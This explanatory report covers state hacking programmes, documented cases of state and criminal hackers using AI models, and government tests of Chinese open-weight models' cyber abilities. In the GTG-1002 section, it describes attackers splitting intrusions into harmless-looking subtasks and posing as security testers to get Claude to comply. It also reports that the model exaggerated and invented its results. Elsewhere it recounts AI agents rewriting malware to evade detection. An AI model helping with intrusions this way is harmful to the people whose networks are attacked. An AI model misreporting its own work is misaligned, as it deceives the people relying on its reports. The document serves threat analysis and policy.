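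Most of the other people on the list work for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda contractor. The EU alleges that the agency's big campaigns need approval from the deputy head of the president's staff, which is useful evidence about how the Kremlin supervises contractors. But the agency spreads disinformation, and Britain had already sanctioned 22 of its 24 employees on the list, so the list adds less about hacking than its length suggests.

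### North Korea

North Korea's main hacking organisation is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military's foreign intelligence agency. The annual threat assessment from ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes a cyber programme that evades sanctions, steals money for the military and collects technical secrets that its weapons programmes lack. Other states' hackers also steal money, but North Korea is the only one of the four states that depends on theft for a noticeable part of its budget.

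The largest theft came on 21 February 2025. Staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, were making a routine transfer of the digital currency ether, which needed approval from several of them. The hackers had already broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used for approvals, and had changed what Bybit's staff would see on their screens. The staff approved what looked like a normal transfer, which gave the hackers control of a Bybit wallet. Bybit announced that someone had moved the wallet's contents to an unknown address, according to the South China Morning Post's *FBI says North Korea stole US$1.5 billion from crypto exchange ByBit*.

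Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It published 51 addresses that held or had held stolen money and asked exchanges to block them. By then the thieves had spread some of the money over thousands of addresses. Every ether transfer is on a public ledger, so anyone can check that the money moved as the FBI described. The ledger doesn't show who owns the addresses, so the link to North Korea rests on the word of the FBI and the companies that trace such payments.

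In March 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). According to CryptoRank, it stole more than $1.3 billion in 2024 and $660 million in 2023. The Bybit theft accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 total. Without it, North Korea would have stolen around $500 million that year, less than in 2023. The written assessment gives a more cautious estimate of at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime.

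North Korea also earns money from workers who use false names to get remote programming jobs at foreign companies. These workers need helpers abroad, such as an Arizona woman who kept company laptops running in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. A US court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Prosecutors said her scheme had placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in $17 million. ODNI warns that such insiders threaten even well-defended targets, because an employee doesn't have to break in. An AI company that hires remote engineers could also unknowingly hire one of these workers.

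Google's analysts attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, the year of the country's largest theft, from Bybit. The Bybit hackers used deception and a supplier's weakness. Trend Micro describes a similar North Korean attack in early 2026, in which hackers put malicious code into a widely used software package to reach the developers who relied on it. The five zero-days in 2024 show that North Korea has, or can get, people able to use unknown flaws, but its thieves don't seem to need such flaws very often.

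In March 2025 Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site with anonymous sources inside North Korea, reported that the country's Reconnaissance General Bureau had opened a unit in Pyongyang called Research Center 227 to develop hacking methods and programs, including ones that use AI. The site said the unit would recruit about 90 specialists from leading universities. Daily NK has broken true stories before, but outsiders can rarely check what its sources tell it, and no government has published evidence about the unit.

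If the report is accurate, the bureau wants AI tools enough to give them dedicated staff. Ninety people could adapt an existing model to hacking and build a scaffold for it. They could not train a leading model from scratch without a large computing centre, which the report doesn't mention.

### Iran

Iran's hackers work mainly for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The Guard Corps has a Cyber Electronic Command, and the ministry runs its own hacking groups. In 2022 the United States sanctioned the ministry over an attack that wiped Albanian government computers. Iran probably attacked Albania because it shelters an Iranian opposition movement. American investigators found that the hackers had broken in about 14 months before the attack, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2019.

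Both organisations spy on dissidents and neighbouring countries, and both attack Israel and its allies. The Guard's hackers are particularly interested in programmable logic controllers, small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial machinery. In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over at least 75 controllers in the United States, many of them at water utilities. An Israeli company made the controllers, and the hackers left the message "you have been hacked, down with Israel" on their screens, according to *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

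A more dangerous campaign followed during the war of 2026. Seven American agencies described it on 7 April and updated their warning in July. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), hackers had been disrupting controllers at water utilities, energy companies and local governments since at least March. They had set up some of their servers as early as January 2025. At one victim, they replaced the instructions that kept equipment within safe limits. Some of the changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a plant could have become unsafe without its operators noticing.

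Some victims lost money or had to interrupt their work, but the agencies did not say how many organisations the hackers had reached. The agencies blamed CyberAv3ngers for the 2023 attacks and tied that group to the Guard. They attributed the 2026 attacks only to "Iranian-affiliated" hackers. CSIS thinks CyberAv3ngers carried out those attacks too, and adds that the group has often exaggerated what it has done.

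The hackers looked for controllers that their owners had connected directly to the internet without proper protection, and operated them with the manufacturers' own software, so they did not need a zero-day. Other Iranian groups are quick to use new public information. Trend Micro saw one of them searching for machines with a flaw in Ivanti software within days of the flaw's announcement. Such speed leaves defenders little time to install the fix, but this matters only for those who would have installed it.

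War has tested Iran's programme harder than Russia's or North Korea's. According to ODNI, Iran struggled to stop or respond to Israeli cyber attacks during twelve days of fighting in June 2025. In 2026 its hackers looked for useful views from Israeli security cameras, disguised spyware as an app for finding bomb shelters, and took over signs at railway stations. A group with links to Iran said in March that it had erased 200,000 systems belonging to an American medical technology company. That figure comes only from the hackers. CSIS describes the overall rise in attacks on the United States as slight. It says the constraints include an internet shutdown in Iran, the reported deaths of senior cyber officials in Israeli air strikes, and the fact that missiles work faster than cyber attacks.

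### Comparing the four states

Google's threat intelligence group publishes the best-known yearly count of zero-days that attackers have used, and it recorded 90 for 2025. The figures by state below come from the group's review, CPO Magazine's *Google Threat Intelligence* (2025), for 2024, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

| State | Zero-days attributed in 2024 | Zero-days attributed in 2025 |
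|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | at least 10 |
| North Korea | 5 | 0 |
| Russia | 3 | part of a group of 5 that Russia shares with the United Arab Emirates and other states |
| Iran | none named | none named |

China probably does lead other states in using zero-days. Charrier and colleagues say Chinese groups have used more of them than any other state's groups for nearly a decade, and Google's chief analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that companies, universities and the government all contribute to the country's supply. The count of ten Chinese cases is less certain, because Google was sure of seven and thought the other three likely, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

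The differences among the other three states are too small to mean much. North Korea's count fell from five to none in a year, but it is very unlikely that the country lost all of its skilled hackers in that time. Google attributed only 42 of the 90 zero-days, so a few cases from the remaining 48 could reverse the order of Russia, North Korea and Iran. Google also revises its totals. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported 97 zero-days for that year, and Google now counts 100.

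The count is also skewed towards attacks that Western firms can see. A zero-day enters it only if someone notices an attack, works out which flaw the attackers used and publishes the finding. The people who do this mostly work for American and European security companies, whose customers are mostly in allied countries and run American software. A Russian zero-day in a program that only Ukrainian offices use is therefore less likely to appear, as is one that China uses against a government in Central Asia. The 2024 breakdown lists one zero-day for South Korea and none for the United States, although the US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. Good hackers are also harder to catch, so a state's count could fall as its hackers improve.

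States can also buy zero-day exploits from commercial spyware companies. In 2025 Google attributed 18 zero-days to these companies and their customers, three more than to all state espionage groups. One of its engineers told The Record that most of these companies sell mainly to governments. A government with money and no researchers could therefore attack with zero-days before any AI model could find them. Mythos-class models would mainly give a state more zero-days, and it would no longer depend on suppliers who might refuse to deal with it.

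The count excludes attacks that do not need a zero-day. The FBI warned in March 2026 that Russian intelligence services were targeting people's messaging-app accounts, and in July the NSA warned about a Russian phishing campaign. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found that the four states have different motives but tend to gain access in the same ways, through software flaws and stolen identities.

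The US threat assessment relies on secret as well as public sources, and readers cannot see the evidence behind its judgements. It ranks the states differently from a simple count. ODNI calls China the most active and persistent threat to American networks and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It describes North Korea's programme as "sophisticated and agile", although Google's table shows zero for the country. It says Iran's successes have come against poorly defended targets. The assessment measures danger to the United States, so it gives little weight to what Russia does in Ukraine.

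### Hacking skill and large research projects

A hacking unit of a few dozen patient people with laptops can do great damage, but training a leading AI model takes a large organisation that can keep specialists, equipment and money together for years. A country's success at hacking is therefore poor evidence that it could train such a model. Its record with other big technical projects may be a better guide.

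Russia has the strongest scientific base of the three. Its military trains hackers at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, and The Insider identified two Bauman graduates who went on to serve in Sandworm's unit. ODNI names only Russia and China as continuing research to improve their most advanced cyber weapons. But ODNI's assessment also says Russia's space industry suffers from underfunding, poor quality control, sanctions and export controls, and an AI project would face at least some of these problems. Russian agencies have also broken into the same network without telling each other, so they might find it hard to share one expensive model.

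North Korea's hackers have only shown that they can run many small operations well, but its weapons scientists built nuclear warheads and missiles that can reach the whole United States. They did this in a poor country under heavy sanctions because the leadership gave them priority over almost everything else. The state can therefore run a large secret project if the leadership makes it a high enough priority, and stolen cryptocurrency gives it foreign money to spend. However, the weapons took decades, and the scientists could use designs and parts that other countries had developed long before. A project that long would be of little use in AI, where the leading developers replace their models every few months.

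Iran also kept large nuclear and missile programmes going for decades under sanctions. In March 2026 ODNI described its government as still in power but badly weakened, with a collapsing economy and years of rebuilding ahead. An AI project would have to compete with missiles and drones for money, and a new computing centre would be an obvious target for further air strikes. Iran's hackers may nevertheless have more to gain from a good model than Russia's, since they have shown the least ability to find new flaws themselves. That gives Iran a strong reason to look for a model trained by someone else.

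## Incident reports of state hackers using AI

Companies that sell AI models or defend networks have caught hackers from all four states using AI. Commercial developers had trained every model these companies could identify. In the early cases, hackers mostly used chatbots for help with research, translation and phishing messages. By the end of 2026, hackers were using AI to carry out most steps of some break-ins, though nearly always with techniques defenders already knew.

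### Chatbot help in 2024 and 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first joint report in February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company watched the infrastructure of hackers it already knew and passed its findings to OpenAI, which looked for the same people among its users. The two companies named five groups from the four states, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts.

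The Russian group, part of the GRU, had asked about satellite communications and radar. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found a spying program that it attributed, with moderate confidence, to the same group. The program used Qwen, an open-weight AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to choose which commands to run on an infected machine. Qwen ran on the servers of an American company, Hugging Face.

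North Korean hackers used AI to look up foreign experts on North Korea and draft messages to deceive them. By 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), North Koreans were also using AI in remote-job fraud that earns money for the state. Some of these workers apparently could not write basic code or professional English without Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

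An Iranian group tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps asked AI to write phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists. Two Chinese groups used AI to translate technical papers, correct code and research companies and intelligence agencies. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that CyberAv3ngers, which had taken over controllers at American water utilities, had asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment.

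Microsoft and OpenAI had seen no significant attack that depended on their models, and OpenAI thought the hackers could have got similar help from ordinary tools. In January 2025 Google said that Iranian groups were the heaviest state users of its Gemini model and that Russian groups used it little. It suggested the Russian groups might be avoiding American services or running models on their own machines. A company's list of the users it caught is therefore a poor guide to which state uses AI most.

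### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation in which Claude was doing most of the hacking. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the victims and the authorities. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic calls the hackers GTG-1002 and says it has "high confidence" that they are a Chinese state-sponsored group.

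The hackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. After a human operator entered a target, the scaffold split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless alone, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It also kept notes that let another operator take over. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed some of its access to other teams. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an exploit or deciding which data to take.

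Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The estimate excludes the skilled work people had already done in designing the scaffold and deciding whom to spy on.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which reduced the time they saved.

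Most of the tools were free security-testing programs. Claude found and exploited weaknesses in particular victims' systems, but Anthropic did not report a zero-day in any widely used product. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that a state group could automate an operation with a 2025 model, but much weaker evidence about the kind of flaw-finding that made Mythos Preview unusual.

### The objections to Anthropic's account

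Security researchers complained that outsiders could check almost nothing in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Companies that report an intrusion normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other defenders can search their own records. Anthropic published none and did not explain how it had identified the Chinese state. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and also thought existing defences would catch most of the free tools the group had used.

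Dan Tentler, an American security specialist, doubted that attackers could get a model to comply so reliably when it often refuses requests from ordinary users or gives them misleading answers. Others pointed out that hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to bring in regulation that would hurt open-weight models. Anthropic also had to correct its summary, which had first given the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, when the actual rate was several per second at peak times.

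Anthropic had shared information privately with the authorities and affected organisations. It had also published the small number of successes and the invented results, both of which reflect poorly on its product. It has since become more open, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several cases.

In 2026, after Tentler expressed doubt, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and US agencies all described intrusions in which AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, did much of the work. Their reports make Anthropic's account of the method believable, but Anthropic is still the only source for the link to the Chinese state.

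### Zero-days and espionage in 2026

On 11 May 2026 Google reported what it called the first confirmed case of hackers using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular free tool for managing computers over the web. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the hackers planned to use it against many victims at once, but their own mistakes probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix.

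Google blamed a criminal group and did not tie it to any state. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google could not identify the model but did not think the hackers had used Gemini. California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, wrote that states are probably using AI this way too. This was a reasonable guess, since states have more money and better hackers. Google's only direct evidence about states was that hackers tied to China and North Korea had shown "significant interest" in finding flaws with AI.

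Evidence about states' everyday use of AI is stronger. In the first half of 2026, Trend Micro documented China-aligned groups using AI at several stages of their attacks for the first time (*2026 H1 APT Report*, 2026). In August, researchers quoted by Bloomberg said Chinese state-affiliated groups were using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), though other factors may have contributed to the rise.

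Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that the company caught using Claude. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds break-in. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. When a security product detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it was no longer detected, though a person still made each targeting decision.

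In July, Microsoft had described one of this group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers. So part of the Russian case, unlike GTG-1002, has an account from another company.

The case most relevant to a Mythos-class model involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, whose connection to any state is uncertain. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group ran Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment, and had it write exploits and test them on the group's own copies of those products.

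In one month this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. In its own laboratory, the group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Other copies of Claude gathered public information on foreign armed forces, a subject that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, and Anthropic named no state sponsor. The students may have hoped to sell their findings, impress an employer or work for the government.

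Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, in the period the September report covers. GTG-10007 used less capable models. A few students could therefore do serious vulnerability research without a Mythos-class model, although Anthropic does not say how many of the possible zero-days were real or how hard they were to find.

### ARTEX

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free scaffold for penetration testing, the break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. A user types in a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. The engineer withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but thousands of copies already existed. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft has not connected ThreatBook to the attacks.

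Hackers were using the AI framework ARTEX by August. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use it for scouting networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. They include Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies, and two North Korean groups. One of the six, Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

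In its best-known operation, in October, Storm-0940 used a backup service run by the American software company ConnectWise to try to break into more than 2,250 of the service's customers. The security company Huntress found that the group had compromised at least 162 of them, or about 7%. Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) instead reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. Both articles cite CrowdStrike, and one may have counted attempts as successes.

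With success rates like these, attackers' advantage comes from making many attempts. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that such tools do not change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. ARTEX also sends bursts of requests that stand out in a network's records, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that later tools might stand out less. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks AI is already making Chinese attacks harder to detect (Lee 2026, in *Dark models*).

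On 4 December the New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported that the US suspected Chinese hackers of using ARTEX to enter several government systems, including CIA and FBI networks. The CIA system held no classified information. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation, and the FBI and CISA declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The severity of the breaches was unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. No agency has officially confirmed a Chinese role.

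### Are Chinese models behind the attacks?

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. At a public event on 12 November he had said that Iran used a Chinese model to disable refrigeration in French supermarkets. He gave no evidence for the link to a Chinese model, and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Others had suspected Russia of the freezer attacks in Europe.

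The FBI published better evidence in an alert the day after that event. It said that Chinese models were the most common on copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It explained that these models were capable and cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when users described their work as penetration testing. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) points out that the alert did not name any government behind the attacks.

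The FBI's finding supports a narrower claim than Bessent's. ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and one Chinese-speaking attacker used Claude Code alongside ARTEX against three South Korean banks. The Russian spies and the Changsha students also used Claude. Using a Chinese model does not show that a hacker is Chinese, since anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

### What the companies cannot see

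A company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests, so it can describe an operation in detail, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. It cannot see what the same people do with a competitor's model or a downloaded one. It can also misidentify who sent a request, because many hackers use stolen access keys, and their requests then appear to come from the keys' owners.

A security company such as Microsoft sees attacks from the victim's side, so it can notice a machine-speed attack whatever model is behind it, but often cannot tell which model that is. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that ARTEX works with almost any model, including ones whose users have removed the safeguards, so no single company's records show all of its activity. Investigators sometimes learn more from the attackers'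 mistakes. Researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents that had attacked its decoy machines. Careful state hackers are less likely to leave such traces.

In publicly reported cases, state hackers rent or download models, and no report describes a state attacking with a model it had trained for the purpose. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, but it suggests that states have had little need of one for ordinary break-ins. An article on Lawfare argues that these break-ins no longer require a frontier model, and that hackers can carry them out with a model on their own hardware.

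When a spy service rents a model, the provider can read what the service is doing and cut it off, as Anthropic did within days. A state that runs its own copy of a model could also keep its zero-day research hidden. The Changsha students tested their exploits on products in their own laboratory, so no victim's network recorded the work, and Anthropic discovered it only because they were using Claude. If a military team did the same research with a model on its own machines, outsiders would have nothing to find until the team used one of the exploits, and perhaps not even then.

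## Tests that measure the gap between leading models and the rest

In the known cases, state hackers rented or downloaded commercial models, so the quality of the best downloadable model matters as much as that of any model their governments might train. Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure that quality by giving leading American models and Chinese open-weight models the same tasks. During 2026 they estimated that the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the leading American ones, depending on the model and the task.

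These tests include no Russian, North Korean or Iranian models. For those three states, the lag mainly shows how long they would have to wait to download a model as good as an earlier American one.

### Short tasks and long attacks

In July 2026 Britain's AISI released its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

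The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

AISI then looked for an older leading model with a similar score. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not a leading model even when it was released.

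From these results AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. In 2025 it had measured six to ten.

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The difference matters to a spy service because a good scaffold or an experienced operator can keep a model on track, but a missing skill is harder to make up for.

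The Chinese models were also much cheaper. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A state could therefore give a weaker model many more tries for the same money, which helps with tasks the model solves only sometimes.

### A common scale

CAISI combines many tests into one rating. It treats models like students sitting an exam and works out, from all the passes and failures, how able each model is and how hard each task is. The chance that a model solves a task then depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

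odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model's odds on a task are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. If two models are 400 points apart, the weaker one's odds are a tenth of the stronger one's on every task. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. The weaker model's odds are then 1 to 10, so it succeeds once in 11 tries, or about 9% of the time. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, the weaker one still succeeds about 47% of the time. The same gap can therefore look small or large depending on how hard the tasks are.

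In May 2026 CAISI gave a score of 800 to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that gap, V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which is about eight months older. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on, so its estimate is more believable.

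That rating covered mathematics, science, programming and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. For the next Chinese model, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured general ability and hacking separately. GLM-5.2 was level with the six-month-older GPT-5.2 in general ability and with the four-month-older Opus 4.6 in hacking. AISI had also found a four-month gap in hacking on its short tasks. Because the two bodies used largely different tasks, their agreement makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 one of the better supported in this field.

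Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* mentions a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead in quality. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement about the size of the gap. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, but they scored 42% and 80% on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language.

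A single rating also works poorly for a model with uneven skills, which could result, for example, from training on another model's answers.

### Building a working exploit

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed ExploitBench to measure how well a model can build an exploit, the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out most. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It does not have to find the flaw.

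The score measures progress through 16 stages, from running the faulty code to making the browser run any program the attacker chooses. A model can therefore get a respectable score without completing an exploit. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

Later that month the two government bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, updated in August, reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the final stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it for 20 on average.

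A half-finished exploit is nearly useless to an amateur, but a state hacker who already builds browser exploits could finish it by hand. Kimi K3 would therefore help an established programme despite scoring zero.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone first gave it access. They called their assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

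The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do. Those safeguards are on for ordinary accounts, so a hacker who rents one of these models that way gets less help from it than its score suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after delaying it two weeks for extra safety testing. CAISI called it the best open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, for Anthropic, that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

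Their main evidence was another run of ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, in which a model has to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Kimi K3 and a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

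Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, so it stands to benefit from warnings about an unrestricted Chinese model. But CAISI's estimate is consistent with such warnings. Counting back four months from August gives April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry that Epoch AI published in November, gives a longer lag. It puts GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. Barry used an index that combines many cyber tests, so a model that builds browser exploits well but does worse at other work would score lower on it.

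A result from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also fits that explanation. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. No open-weight model had done better in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. As with GLM-5.2, the gap seems to be wider for long attacks than for short tasks.

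| Chinese model | Tester | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | general ability | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | general ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI and CAISI | cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 32-step attack | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, quoted by The Straits Times | cyber tasks | about 4 months |
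| GLM-5.3 | Barry | index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.3 is nearly a Mythos-class model. It builds exploits for known flaws about as well as Mythos Preview did, but these tests do not measure how well it finds zero-days in real software.

### Finding flaws is a different skill

Some people were already comparing a Chinese model with Mythos in June, on much weaker evidence. Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the American security company Semgrep published a blog post about it called "We have Mythos at home". Semgrep had tested whether models could spot one common type of flaw, in which an application shows someone a record without checking that the person is allowed to see it. The hospital program that let anybody read patients' letters had this type of flaw.

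In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%. The score combines the share of reported flaws that were real with the share of real flaws that the model reported. SC Media reported that the Claude model was Opus 4.6, which was four months old, and that Semgrep had run the test only once, on one dataset. Semgrep warned against drawing wider conclusions. It compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, but not with Mythos Preview.

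An intruder can often use a flaw like this just by requesting the right page. A browser flaw is of little use without a complete exploit, so a good score at spotting the first kind of flaw is weak evidence that a model can exploit a browser. Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, made the same distinction when he told SC Media that "Mythos's real flex was exploit generation" and that no open-weight model came close. He was right about GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 came out in August.

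A test from November shows that a model can be good at finding flaws and still do badly at exploiting them. The Israeli company A Security built web applications with hidden flaws and gave each model the same 100 leads to follow up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had scored zero on Anthropic's exploit tests, came first and found 93% of the flaws. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security made the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. The test did not include any Anthropic models.

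V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with about $10 to $32 for the American models, though these figures leave out part of the cost of a full search. A state that already employs exploit builders could use a cheap model like this to supply them with flaws, but a state without them couldn't use most of the flaws it found, except for simple ones like the hospital's.
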